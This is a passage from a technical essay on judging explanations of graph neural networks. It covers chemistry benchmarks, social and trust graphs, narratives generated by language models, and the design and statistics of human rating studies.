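A scores highest if the true explanation is the ring, B if it is the nitro group or the bond joining the two, and C if it is the ring and nitro group together. The scores also depend on how the nitro group is defined, because B's score against the nitro group rises from 0.67 to 1 if the group includes the bond that attaches it to the ring.

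The pictures and the network are the same in every row. We could fill in the whole table without knowing anything about how the network reached its prediction.

### What chemists know about mutagenicity

A structural alert, or toxicophore, is a substructure associated with a toxic effect. Lhasa Limited's *Derek Nexus version 6.3 Mutagenicity QMRF* (2023) documents a commercial program that predicts toxicity from such alerts. Experts write each alert using toxicity data and what they know about the biological mechanism.

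Nitro and amino groups attached to aromatic rings are well-known alerts for mutagenicity, but there are many others. Kazius and colleagues' work led to a list of 29 approved toxicophores. Coquin, Canipa and colleagues later looked for patterns in compounds that had tested positive in the Ames test, the standard bacterial test for mutagenicity (*New structural alerts for Ames mutagenicity discovered using emerging pattern mining techniques*, 2014). They used the resulting clusters of compounds to develop new alerts, and described the source datasets as "large and biased".

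A mutagenic molecule therefore doesn't need a nitro or amino group. Benzo[a]pyrene, a pollutant in tobacco smoke, consists of five fused carbon rings and the hydrogens attached to them. If a network correctly predicts that it is mutagenic, the explanation has to involve the rings or the hydrogens, because the graph contains nothing else. Under Luo and colleagues' standard, neither would count as part of a correct explanation.

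Benzo[a]pyrene also shows that the chemical cause may not be part of the input graph. It becomes dangerous when enzymes convert it into a more reactive compound that binds to DNA. Lhasa Limited's alerts can cover compounds like this, which are harmless until the body metabolises them. An explainer can only point to the part of the original molecule that will later change. Other parts of a molecule can cancel the effect of an alert, which is one reason some nitro compounds are not mutagenic.

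These cases limit what the nitro-and-amino standard can be used to evaluate. Luo and colleagues calculated accuracy only for mutagenic molecules because they knew of no motif that makes a molecule non-mutagenic. But a mutagenic molecule with neither group has no bonds that count as correct under this standard, so its explanation can't be scored either.

One of Qiu and colleagues' examples is a mutagenic molecule with no recognised motif. They preferred PAGE's explanation because the network's prediction for the highlighted part was closest to its prediction for the whole molecule. They suggest that such explanations could help chemists discover new patterns. That is a reasonable use, but the highlighted part is at first only a hypothesis about the network. Showing that it causes mutations would take laboratory work.

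### Why a chemically correct picture can mislead

A program that highlights every bond between nitrogen and oxygen would find the nitro group in 4-nitrotoluene without running the network. Real explainers do use the network, but their biases can produce the same result. For example, a method that tends to give high scores to uncommon elements will often highlight nitro groups in molecules made mostly of carbon and hydrogen, so its pictures will look chemically informed even if the network ignores nitro groups.

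A picture that contradicts the chemistry can be more useful, because it may reveal a shortcut like those in McCloskey and colleagues' experiments. If most nitro compounds in the training data also contain chlorine and an explainer highlights the chlorine, the picture will look wrong to a chemist, but it is a sign that the network may miss nitro compounds without chlorine.

A researcher can check whether the explainer made a mistake by replacing the chlorine with hydrogen in many such molecules. If the predicted probability of "mutagenic" hardly changes, the unexpected picture is evidence against the explainer.

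### Real molecules with computed labels

One way to reduce the uncertainty is to keep the real molecules but replace the laboratory results with labels computed from a known rule. In 2020, Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, did this for four classification tasks. A molecule was positive if it contained:

- a benzene ring
- a fluoride and a carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen)
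- an unbranched carbon chain and a carbonyl group
- an amine, an ether and a benzene ring

The rule determines which atoms a correct explanation should highlight. If a molecule contains a fragment twice, highlighting either copy or both can count as correct. The researchers used McCloskey and colleagues' balanced datasets. The one for fluoride and carbonyl had 1,200 molecules with both, 1,200 with neither, 1,200 with only fluoride, and 1,200 with only carbonyl. They also included a regression task based on a formula that gives each atom a fixed weight, so the correct explanation is a number for every atom.

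For each combination of task, network type and explainer, the researchers tried 195 network configurations and kept the most accurate tenth, which all scored above 95% on their tasks. CAM and Integrated Gradients matched the planted rules best and varied least between configurations. Attention weights did poorly. Explanations also matched the rules less well late in training, even when the network was not overfitting, so two equally accurate versions of a network can produce different explanations. The study doesn't establish whether the network's rule changed or only the quality of the explanation.

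Even when the labels are computed from a rule, the network may not learn that rule. The last rule in the list above is almost the same as one that McCloskey and colleagues' near-perfect network failed to learn, so an explanation may score low because the network didn't learn the rule.

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues addressed this by making networks worse on purpose and checking whether the explanations got worse too. They shuffled the labels of 0% to 100% of the training molecules, then compared each network's accuracy with how well its explanations matched the rule. They measured the relationship with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two always rise and fall together and about 0 if they are unrelated. CAM had the highest values overall. For one type of network on the benzene task, the quality of CAM's explanations closely tracked the network's accuracy, but the quality of explanations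 made by multiplying the gradient by the input did not.

The researchers also created shortcuts in the training data. In this experiment, the label depended only on whether a molecule contained a fragment P. Half of the training molecules had neither P nor another fragment, Q. The other half all had P, and the researchers gradually increased the share that also had Q. In their illustrated example, the network became worse at recognising molecules with P alone and better at recognising those with both. CAM's explanations increasingly highlighted both fragments. A chemist who knew the labelling rule would see the highlighting of Q as an error, although it reflected what the network had learned from the data.

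CAM and Integrated Gradients did consistently well on this test, but its scoring would penalise an explainer that correctly showed a network relying only on Q. Once every positive training molecule contains both fragments, Q alone is enough to predict the label, yet the scoring still treats both P and Q as the correct explanation.

### B-XAIC and the problem of empty explanations

B-XAIC, the benchmark by Proszewska and colleagues, applies the same idea to 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds. It has seven tasks:

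- detecting boron
- detecting phosphorus
- detecting any of four halogens, such as chlorine
- detecting indole, a structure made of two fused rings
- detecting PAINS, a collection of substructures that often cause false positives in drug screening
- deciding whether a molecule has more than four rings
- deciding whether it has a ring of more than six atoms

The benchmark's main addition is a test for molecules that lack the pattern the network is trained to detect. If a network correctly predicts that a molecule contains no boron, no particular atom is responsible, so Proszewska and colleagues expect roughly equal scores across the molecule. For these molecules, an explanation gets 1 if none of its scores is a statistical outlier and 0 otherwise. When the pattern is present, they score the ranking of atoms or bonds with ROC AUC.

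They focus on GIN, the most accurate of the networks they tested. Averaged over the tasks, some of the results were:

| Explainer | Atoms, nothing to find | Atoms, pattern present | Bonds, nothing to find | Bonds, pattern present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
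| GNNExplainer | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| PGExplainer | – | – | 0.05 | 0.37 |

The gradient-based methods in the table locate a pattern better than GNNExplainer does, but they often highlight something when the pattern is absent. GNNExplainer does so less often, but it ranks the relevant atoms only slightly better than chance when the pattern is present. A figure that shows only mutagenic molecules would hide this difference.

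The benchmark also averages the two scores, which can mislead because a method that never highlights anything would come first. An explainer that gave every atom the same value would score 1 when there is nothing to find and 0.5 when there is a pattern, for an average of 0.75. The best average in the study was 0.67 for atoms and 0.54 for bonds.

Expecting equal scores is also questionable. A network might treat each carbon as weak evidence that a molecule contains no boron, and each phosphorus as strong evidence. A faithful explanation would then give phosphorus a different score from carbon, and would be marked wrong on the benchmark.

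Proszewska and colleagues found that explanation methods sometimes highlighted atoms next to the relevant pattern instead of the pattern itself. They attribute this to message passing. Even similar methods could produce very different pictures of the same molecule. In one set of examples without the pattern, one method scored every atom near 0 and another scored every atom at about 4.5, so no single threshold would work for both.

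They argue that GIN's accuracy suggests it uses the right chemical features, and conclude that the explainers are at fault. They report an F1 score above 98% for GIN on every task, but their detailed results show about 93% for PAINS and for large rings. They also acknowledge that they cannot guarantee any of the networks learned the intended rule. The evidence that the explainers are at fault is therefore strongest for tasks such as boron, where GIN's F1 score is 99.96% and the input directly labels the relevant atom.

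### Using these results for mutagenicity

The rankings don't carry over well, even from one set of molecules to another. Integrated Gradients was one of the two best methods for Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues, but in B-XAIC it did worse than plain gradient saliency at scoring atoms, whether or not the pattern was present. The training data may explain part of the difference. Integrated Gradients compares each molecule with a blank version of it, and Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues added blank molecules with random labels to the training data so that their networks would treat them as neutral. A network trained without them may give a blank molecule a strong prediction, which would distort the comparison.

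Of the seven B-XAIC tasks, PAINS is the most like mutagenicity, because any of many different alerts can make a molecule positive. It was also the hardest task for most of the networks. GIN's F1 score was 93%, compared with 80% for GCN and 65% for GAT, two other common designs. When a network makes so many mistakes, an explanation that misses the alert may still be true to how the network made its prediction. PAINS is simpler than mutagenicity, though, because its labels follow exactly from the structure and involve no metabolism or measurement error.

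An explainer that cannot find the one atom known to determine a prediction is unlikely to be reliable when dozens of alerts are possible, but one that finds the atom may still fail on the harder task.

Researchers can make the test more relevant by building it from the molecules they want to explain. They could relabel the 4,337 molecules in Mutagenicity by whether a nitro group is attached to a ring, then train the same type of network on the new labels. They would alter some molecules to check that the network has learned the rule, then run each explainer with the settings they plan to use on the real task.

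A missing ring in an explainer's mutagenicity pictures is little evidence about the network if the explainer shows the nitro group but leaves out the ring, and so is a highlighted ring if it highlights rings even in molecules without a nitro group. The network trained on the laboratory labels may have learned a different rule, so researchers would still need to test it separately by altering molecules and checking its predictions.

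## Reading explanations of social, trust and text graphs

Someone judging an explanation of a molecule's graph can look up which groups of atoms chemists associate with mutations, but no comparable list exists for forum threads or for trust between strangers who trade online. Readers of graphs of these threads and relationships usually see the explanation first and then think of a reason why it makes sense.

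### The two stories about Reddit-Binary

Reddit-Binary is a set of 2,000 threads from the forum site Reddit. Each node is a user, and an edge joins two users if either replied to the other. Threads from the communities IAmA and AskReddit have the label "question and answer", and threads from TrollXChromosomes and atheism have the label "discussion". The label depends only on the community, so a long argument on AskReddit still counts as question and answer.

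GNNExplainer's pictures of question-and-answer threads show hubs, a few users connected to many others, whom Ying and colleagues interpret as experts. Its pictures of discussions look like trees, which they interpret as reactions to a single topic. They cite the same 2018 study of conflict between online communities for both interpretations.

If the pictures had been reversed, with hubs in discussions and trees in question-and-answer threads, we could say that a few provocative users attract most of the replies in a discussion, and that each question leads to an answer, which leads to follow-up questions. These stories sound about as sensible as the published ones, so finding a story that fits the picture is weak evidence that the explainer is right.

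The hubs may not be experts. On IAmA, the hub is probably the person answering everyone else's questions, while on AskReddit it may be the person whose question everyone else is answering. The edges do not show who replied to whom, so both kinds of thread produce the same star shape.

The tree-like pattern is even less informative. The average thread has 430 users and 498 edges (Cai and Wang, 2018, *A simple yet effective baseline for non-attributed graph classification*). A tree with 430 nodes has 429 edges, so a typical thread is close to being a tree. Small connected pieces of it will often be trees, whatever the graph neural network used to make its prediction, and a star with one hub is also a tree.

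### Classifying threads without recognising experts

A network might not need anything like the concept of an expert to classify threads. Cai and Wang described each user by their degree (the number of people they are connected to) and the minimum, maximum, average and standard deviation of their neighbours' degrees. They summarised these numbers for each thread and gave them to a standard classifier, which reached 92.1% accuracy, compared with 92.4% for GIN, a graph network.

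*A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (2019) reports a larger gap. With degree as the node feature, a simple baseline scored 82.2%, while four graph networks scored 84.3% to 89.9%. Across the study's social datasets, networks given the degree also tended to need about one fewer layer. The suggested reason is that most networks otherwise use their first layer to compute the degree.

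Thread size might also help separate the classes, since some communities are busier than others. Cai and Wang give no accuracy for size alone on Reddit-Binary, but they cite earlier work in which simple features such as the number of nodes rivalled early graph-classification methods on other benchmarks. Before interpreting Reddit pictures, a reader could check this in minutes by training a classifier on the number of users alone. If that classifier did well, a network could be using size, and no small highlighted subgraph would show that.

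We can see one network's rule directly. In *DT+GNN*, Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) trained a graph network and then replaced its internal components with decision trees, which a person can read as a series of yes-or-no questions. The resulting model was 87% accurate on Reddit-Binary, the same as GIN in their tests. It first finds the hubs, as the expert story would suggest. It then counts the hubs' neighbours who interacted with at least two other users, and predicts "question and answer" if there are 25 or more.

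This rule does not fit the expert story well. If one person answered 100 people who spoke to nobody else, the count would be zero and the network would predict "discussion". A ten-edge picture, the size Ying and colleagues chose for real graphs, could not show the whole rule because it can include at most ten of the 25 neighbours. The network explained in the GNNExplainer pictures may have learned a different rule, but the example shows that a network can find the hubs and still base its prediction on other users.

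Before running an explainer, readers can write down what they expect each class to look like and which pictures would count against that expectation. This helps protect them against stories fitted after the fact. They can also hide the class labels and ask someone who knows the story to sort the pictures. If that person does no better than chance, the story does not describe the pictures. If the sorting works, the pictures differ in the expected way, but the network may still rely on something else.

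### What counts as a wrong account in the Bitcoin networks

For trust networks, Vu and Thai used a fixed rule instead of a story. Their data came from two Bitcoin trading platforms, Bitcoin-Alpha with 3,783 accounts and Bitcoin-OTC with 5,881. Members rate each other from −10 (total distrust) to +10 (total trust). Vu and Thai used these ratings to label accounts as trustworthy or not, then trained a network to predict the labels. The network was 93.9% accurate on Bitcoin-Alpha and 89.5% on Bitcoin-OTC.

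Vu and Thai acknowledge that they do not know which neighbours the network uses. They count a highlighted account as wrong if it has not rated the target account or has rated it negatively. Precision is the share of highlighted accounts that are not wrong. They compared PGM-Explainer with GNNExplainer and with their own adaptation of SHAP, an explainer based on Shapley values:

| Platform and number of accounts highlighted | PGM-Explainer | SHAP | GNNExplainer |
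|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-Alpha, 3 | 0.873 | 0.537 | 0.375 |
| Bitcoin-Alpha, 4 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.332 |
| Bitcoin-Alpha, 5 | 0.848 | 0.465 | 0.307 |
| Bitcoin-OTC, 3 | 0.833 | 0.607 | 0.385 |
| Bitcoin-OTC, 4 | 0.817 | 0.587 | 0.338 |
| Bitcoin-OTC, 5 | 0.808 | 0.566 | 0.312 |

Of the five accounts PGM-Explainer highlights on Bitcoin-Alpha, about four have rated the target positively. For GNNExplainer, it is one or two.

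The rule assumes that the network evaluates an account using only the people who trust it directly. But the network has three layers, so it can use accounts up to three steps away. It might, for example, give more weight to a rating from someone whom others trust. If so, an explainer that correctly highlighted those others would get a lower precision score under the rule.

The rule makes even less sense for an account that the network classifies as untrustworthy. The obvious reason for that classification is that other members rated the account negatively, yet the rule counts all of those members as wrong. Vu and Thai do not mention limiting the test to trustworthy accounts.

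The network's input may not show who rated the target negatively. The node features summarise the ratings that an account has given, for example as an average. If a member gives nine accounts +10 and the target −10, that member's average is +8. Unless the edges carry the individual ratings, the member appears in the input as a generous rater connected to the target. If this raises the target's predicted trustworthiness, a faithful explanation should include the member, but under the rule that would count as an error.

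For any account with enough positive raters, a program could get a precision of 1 by listing a few of them, without running the network. PGM-Explainer's high precision shows that it tends to pick accounts a person would consider relevant. GNNExplainer's low precision may mean that it performed badly, or that the network relied on accounts the rule excludes.

### Judging highlighted words in Graph-SST2

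Text seems better suited to judgement by eye, because anyone who knows the language can read it. Graph-SST2 contains 70,042 short texts, averaging about ten words, labelled as positive or negative. Each word is a node, and the edges are grammatical relationships that a parser finds. Each node has 768 numbers as its features (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022, *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*). Nobody can read those numbers, but a drawing can label each node with its word.

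SubgraphX's developers compared explainers on two of these sentences. The network correctly predicted "positive" for the first, and SubgraphX highlighted the phrase "makes old story new", while GNNExplainer and PGExplainer highlighted words less related to the sentiment. The second sentence was negative, but the network predicted "positive". Every explainer except PGExplainer highlighted "truly going to inspire", which suggests that the network responded to positive words and did not account for the context that made the sentence negative.

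We cannot learn much about the network from the first example. A person would call the sentence positive because of that phrase, and the network also classified it as positive, but possibly for a different reason. The control that used SubgraphX's search without Shapley values also found the phrase, so the example does not show that Shapley values helped. In a graph of grammatical relationships, a connected piece is often a readable phrase, which gives both methods an advantage over those that pick scattered words.

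The second example is more useful because the network wrongly predicted "positive", so its reason cannot simply be the one a human reader would give for the correct answer. Even here, a reader who knows about the error will look for positive words and feel satisfied on finding some. To check the explanation, a researcher could replace "truly going to inspire" with a neutral phrase. If the network still predicted "positive", the original phrase alone would not explain the mistake.

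SubgraphX's developers also praise it for including fewer neutral words, such as "the" and "me". On Graph-SST2, this praise may be mistaken, because the numbers representing each word come from BERT, a language model that can compute them from the whole sentence. If it did, the numbers for "the" could carry information about the words around it. The network could then use "the" as evidence of sentiment, and a faithful explanation would highlight it even though it looks like noise.

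Scoring words one at a time can also hide how they combine, as in "not good", which means something that neither word means alone. Xiong and colleagues address this for graphs in general. They score the paths along which information travels through the network, then add up the scores of all the paths that stay within a chosen group of nodes. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, but their method computes the total in a single backward pass. This could show that "not good" counts as a unit, although someone still has to choose the group of words to score.

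### Why large social graphs are hard to draw

The users in Reddit-Binary have no features, so a drawing of a graph shows hundreds of identical dots, unlike a drawing of a molecule, where the atoms have familiar names. We cannot read the users' comments or tell whether a hub is an expert, the person who started the thread or a bot.

Density makes this worse, because a person can have hundreds of contacts while an atom forms only a few bonds. Müller and colleagues also used COLLAB, a dataset of researchers and their collaborators. Its graphs average 74 people and about 2,457 collaborations, or roughly 66 per person. Drawn in full, such a graph is a tangle of lines. Their interactive viewer shows only an excerpt around an "interesting region" because most of the graphs in their datasets are too large to display. A person or program has to choose that region, and the reader cannot see the rest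 of the graph.

*GraphXAIN* uses a graph of 400 basketball players with 21,242 Twitter connections and shows seven players per explanation. The number seven comes from a 1956 theory about how many items people can hold in mind, not from the model's behavior. Seven players can have at most 21 connections between them, about 0.1% of the total. The graph neural network has two layers, so a prediction can draw on a player's contacts and their contacts' contacts, which may include a large part of the league.

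Some explanations are too large to draw. Baghershahi, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *From Nodes to Narratives*, ran GNNExplainer on networks whose nodes carry text. On WikiCS, which links Wikipedia articles about computer science, its explanations contained an average of 1,931 nodes. Keeping only those nodes preserved 99% of the predictions, but keeping a random half of each neighbourhood preserved 93%. On Liar, a dataset of political statements, the explanations averaged 474 nodes, yet keeping only the target node preserved every prediction. A picture of such an explanation would suggest that the neighbours mattered, although the network could make the same prediction without them.

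### Adding text to the picture

Language models can describe these explanations in words. One reason to do this, according to *Exploring Concept Subspace for Self-explainable Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026), is that people cannot always interpret a subgraph, even when the network was built to select it and base its prediction on it.

*GraphXAIN* prompts the language model GPT-4o to write a narrative from a description of the data, the network's prediction and GNNExplainer's output. For one basketball player, the network predicted a high salary. GNNExplainer gave its highest feature score, 0.615, to the position "power forward-center", but the narrative omits this feature and presents the player's position as a small forward, which scored 0.599, as central. It also includes the claims that small forwards often earn more and that playing many games is a sign of reliability.

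These reasons come from the language model. GNNExplainer's scores do not show whether a feature raised or lowered the predicted salary. One heavily weighted connection is to a player with a low salary, yet according to the narrative, the connections "further supported the prediction".

A second narrative concerns the film *8½*, for which the network predicted a rating of 7.96 out of 10. The narrative links the film's low box-office revenue to its possible artistic value. If the revenue had been high, the language model could have generated a narrative that linked it to popularity and supported the same conclusion. The Reddit stories have the same problem, but here a program generates the story.

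The researchers expect the narratives to be more effective with real player names, which the dataset conceals, because the language model could then use background information about each player. This would probably make the narratives more convincing, but the network never had that information, so the information cannot explain the network's prediction. The researchers evaluated the narratives through human ratings, which do not test faithfulness.

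For comparison, they also show a plain description of the basketball example that lists all seven feature scores. They consider it less valuable than the narrative, but it is easier to check against GNNExplainer's output. Even this description includes the claim that the number of games pushed the prediction towards "high salary", which the scores do not support.

Baghershahi and colleagues try to connect the text more closely to the network. Their method, GSPELL, converts the network's internal numbers for each node into a form that a language model can take as input alongside the text. The language model then labels each neighbour as supporting the prediction or not, and the supporting neighbours become the explanation. Because the explanation names specific nodes, the researchers can remove those nodes and see how this affects the prediction.

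On Cora, removing the nodes that the language model described as supporting the prediction lowered the network's accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the same number of random nodes. On WikiCS, the drops were 4.2 and 0 points. So the language model picks out nodes that matter more than random ones. But removing the nodes it described as not supporting the prediction lowered accuracy by 7.8 points on Cora and 4.7 on WikiCS. These groups may have been larger, so the drops are not directly comparable, but the results give little reason to trust the language model's division into supporting and opposing nodes.

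The test also doesn't check the reasons given in the text. In one example, the network assigned a product to "Sports & Outdoors". GSPELL counted a neighbouring product as support because it was "possibly a yoga mat or a resistance band", and rejected another that might be protein powder. This is a sensible way to categorise products, but the network might have treated protein powder as strong evidence because people often buy it with sports equipment.

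GSPELL's explanations are easier to read than GNNExplainer's because they are much smaller, with about 2 nodes instead of 18 on Cora. They also preserve fewer predictions, 86.5% compared with 96.5%. Baghershahi and colleagues acknowledge that the text does not trace the network's computation and may not give the true causes of a prediction. So far, these methods have made explanations easier to read without showing that the written reasons are what led to the network's predictions.

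## Asking people to rate explanations

So far, the researchers who built the explainers have mostly judged the pictures themselves. Some papers instead have every rater score explanations on the same scale, and report the scores. This makes it harder to rely on a few flattering examples, but whether readers can learn anything about the network from the scores depends on the question raters are asked and what they can see when they answer it.

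### Ten users and 48 handwritten digits

PGM-Explainer looks for nodes whose features are statistically associated with a network's prediction. Vu and Thai tested it on graphs made from images of handwritten digits. Each node is a small patch of the image, and its features are the patch's brightness and position. The network classified 90.4% of the test digits correctly.

Vu and Thai randomly chose 48 graphs that the network had classified correctly and explained each one with PGM-Explainer, SHAP and a gradient method. They left out GNNExplainer because the network's code did not accept edges with fractional weights. Ten users saw the highlighted patches in red boxes and scored each explanation from 0 to 10 for how important they thought those patches were to the network's prediction.

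PGM-Explainer scored much higher than the other two methods. Vu and Thai conclude that the nodes it selects are "more intuitive" and "might be more important" to the network. The study supports the first claim but not the second, because the users could not run the network or change a patch to see the effect. Someone who sees a 7 with three patches boxed can judge whether those patches help a person recognise a 7, but cannot tell whether the network used them.

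A network can rely on features that people don't expect, as with the highlighted corners in Groß and colleagues' digit graphs. If Vu and Thai's network also relied on corners, an explainer that boxed a corner would have been right, but users would probably have given it a low score.

The methods also differed in how many patches they could highlight. PGM-Explainer chose two to four for each digit, with an average of 3.08, while the others always highlighted three. This flexibility may explain part of PGM-Explainer's lead.

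### Twenty practitioners and a written narrative

*GraphXAIN* reports a survey of fifteen academic researchers and five industry practitioners in machine learning and data science. Each person saw six explanations in random order, three of a basketball player's predicted salary and three of a film's predicted rating. For each task, one explanation was GNNExplainer's subgraph with its feature scores, one was a narrative written by a language model, and one combined the two. After each explanation, participants rated their agreement with eight statements from 1 to 5. The averages were:

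| Statement, shortened | Subgraph | Narrative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understand the explanation | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| It gave me insight into the factors | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| I am satisfied with its clarity and thoroughness | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| I feel confident in the prediction | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| It is convincing | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
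| It is suitable for communicating predictions | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| I am likely to use this method | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

The combination beat the subgraph on all eight statements, after correction for multiple comparisons. The narrative alone beat the subgraph on four: understanding, satisfaction, convincingness and communication. Nineteen of the twenty participants called the narratives a useful addition.

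People can reliably report whether they understood something, so the first result is credible. The statements about trust and confidence are more troubling, because explanations get higher ratings on them for making the prediction look right. An explanation that revealed a bad reason for a prediction should lower trust in that prediction, so it would be rated poorly. None of the statements covers whether the narrative matches GNNExplainer's output, and the basketball narrative left out the feature with the highest score.

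The survey also had no placebo, such as a narrative written by the language model from shuffled GNNExplainer scores. If participants liked that narrative just as much as the real one, the ratings would reflect the quality of the writing rather than the content of the explanation.

### Authors who rated their own method without knowing it

Baghershahi and colleagues used the same eight criteria to compare GSPELL, their own method, with GNNExplainer. They acted as the expert raters, but hid the method names and randomised the order of the explanations. The test covered ten predictions on Cora and ten on a network of Amazon products. For each prediction, they saw the original text, the predicted label and the texts of the nodes each method had selected. They did not see the written reasons that are GSPELL's main selling point, so they judged only the choice of nodes.

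The results were mixed. On Cora, GSPELL scored higher for trustworthiness (3.1 against 2.7) but lower for insightfulness (3.1 against 3.3). On the Amazon products, it scored lower for trustworthiness (3.05 against 3.30) but higher for insightfulness (3.25 against 2.95). The largest difference on any criterion was 0.5, for satisfaction on Cora, where the scores had a standard deviation of about 1.

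Those Cora figures come from one rater, while four people rated the Amazon explanations. The paper also mentions briefing three experts, but the averages match ten scores per method on Cora and forty on Amazon, which fits one rater and four raters respectively.

Raters may have been able to identify the methods even with the names hidden. GSPELL's explanations on Cora are much smaller than GNNExplainer's, so someone who had worked on GSPELL could easily have guessed which was which. The researchers deserve credit for publishing results that do not clearly favour their method. Perfect blinding would have kept raters from favouring a method by name, but they would still have had to judge from the texts which neighbours ought to matter.

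### What the raters could know

Some studies do not ask participants about the network. In *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), participants read a sentence from a film review, saw whether it was positive or negative, and chose the best of several graphs with highlighted words. The instructions defined a good explanation partly as the "rational cause" of the sentence's sentiment, so a participant could answer every question correctly without considering any network.

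Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*, gave raters more information. Ten people judged ten subgraphs from Cora. Beside each subgraph, they saw the network's predicted probabilities for the full graph, for the subgraph, and for two versions of the subgraph with a part removed, so they could see whether the subgraph reproduced the original prediction and whether removing a part changed it. They were more likely to accept an explanation when the subgraph reproduced the prediction.

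These raters had real evidence about the network, but it came from the displayed probabilities, which a computer could compare without human raters. The ratings also show that this kind of evidence affects which explanations people accept.

### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) illustrates it with two arguments. The first is that all cats are animals and no animals can fly, so no cats can fly. The second replaces cats with birds. Both are logically valid, but people reject the one about birds more often.

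To test whether this bias affects comparisons of explainers, González and colleagues used language models that answer questions by selecting words from a passage. One model was fairly accurate. They trained another to select the first occurrence of the question's last word in the passage. When asked when a name was first recorded, a person looks for a date, but this model selects the word "recorded".

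Participants had to predict which words the model would select. Some saw no explanation, while others saw the ten words that either plain gradients or Integrated Gradients scored highest. After each answer, they saw what the model had actually selected. The study collected about 4,300 answers from 123 people. The table shows the share of correct predictions:

| Model and passages | No explanation | Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
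|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, ordinary passages | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Strange rule, ordinary passages | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Strange rule, passages with a distracting sentence | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Integrated Gradients ranks first when the model behaves as people expect, but plain gradients rank first when it follows the strange rule. A study that used only the accurate model would therefore have recommended Integrated Gradients. Without explanations, participants facing the strange rule gave the correct answer 48% of the time and the model's answer only 16% of the time, even though they kept seeing what the model did.

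In a second experiment, 48 people looked at explanations from two models and chose the model they thought would perform better. When one model was good and the other followed the strange rule, people chose correctly 95% of the time with Integrated Gradients and 89% with gradients, a difference that could be due to chance. When the weaker model was mediocre instead, they still chose correctly 85% of the time with gradients, but only 52% with Integrated Gradients, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

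This does not show that gradients are more faithful. González and colleagues leave open the possibility that Integrated Gradients described the models better but highlighted words that looked irrelevant to non-experts. Their participants also read text, so the effect sizes may not carry over to graphs. But the problem applies to any task where raters already have an opinion about the answer. Chemists expect to see a nitro group in a mutagenic molecule, and everybody has an idea of which features identify a 7.

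Researchers could reproduce the strange rule on graphs by labelling molecules according to a property no chemist would expect, such as whether they contain an even number of oxygen atoms. After checking that the network had learned the rule, they could call the classes A and B so that raters couldn't rely on chemical knowledge. González and colleagues also suggest invented settings, clear instructions and no time pressure, since people rely more on their existing beliefs when they hurry.

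### Why 1,440 scores are not 1,440 observations

If each of Vu and Thai's ten users scored all three explanations of all 48 digits, the study produced 10 × 48 × 3 = 1,440 scores. These scores are not independent, because a generous user gives high scores to everything, a very clear digit can make every explanation look good, and ten users score the same picture.

If the users always agreed, nine of them would add nothing, and the study would contain only 144 separate pieces of information, one per picture. If each user gave a method the same score for every digit, it would contain only 30, one for each combination of user and method.

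To compare two methods, we can take the difference between the scores one user gave them for the same digit. This cancels out general generosity and easy digits. But some users will like one method more than other users do, and some digits will suit one method better. With R raters and G graphs, the variance of the average difference is

$$\text{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{G} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{RG}$$

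where σ_R measures how much raters vary in their preference between the methods, σ_G how much graphs vary in which method they favour, and σ_E the remaining noise.

Suppose these three values are 1, 1.5 and 2 points. With ten raters and 48 graphs, the average difference has a standard error of 0.39 points. Treating the 480 differences as independent would give 0.12, which makes the result look about three times as precise as it is. The 480 differences give about as much precision as 47 independent ones. To be much more precise, the study would need more raters, because even an unlimited number of graphs would leave a standard error of 0.32.

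Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, handle this problem with a block bootstrap. For the digit study, the bootstrap would draw ten users at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and draw 48 digits in the same way. It would then calculate the average difference between two methods in this sample and repeat the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results would give a range for the true difference that allows for variation between users and between digits, although ten users are too few for a precise range.

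Vu and Thai base their conclusion on plots of the score distributions. Liu and colleagues run a standard t-test on 100 scores from ten people. The test assumes that the scores are independent, but scores from the same person are not, so the p-value of almost zero overstates the certainty.

*GnnXemplar* (2025) also pools repeated answers. In its survey, 60 people each made five choices between a text and a subgraph that conveyed the same explanation. They chose text in 200 of the 300 comparisons, and a binomial test gave a p-value below 0.0001. In the worst case, 40 people would have chosen text every time and 20 never, leaving 60 independent observations and a p-value of about 0.01. That would still support a preference for text, but less strongly. The paper also tests each question separately, which avoids the problem because each person answers each question only once. People clearly preferred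 text on four of the five questions. For the fifth, the researchers had deliberately chosen a small, simple subgraph.

### A better rating study

Raters can recognise a method from its pictures even when its name is hidden. In the digit study, for example, any picture with two or four boxes had to come from PGM-Explainer. All pictures should use the same layout, colours and line widths, and the people who built an explainer should not rate it. Researchers can check the blinding by asking raters at the end to sort the pictures by method. If raters do much better than chance, the pictures revealed which methods produced them.

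Matching the sizes of the explanations removes one such clue. If PGM-Explainer highlights four patches for a digit, the other methods should also highlight four. This removes PGM-Explainer's advantage of choosing its own size, so a separate comparison could let every method choose its own.

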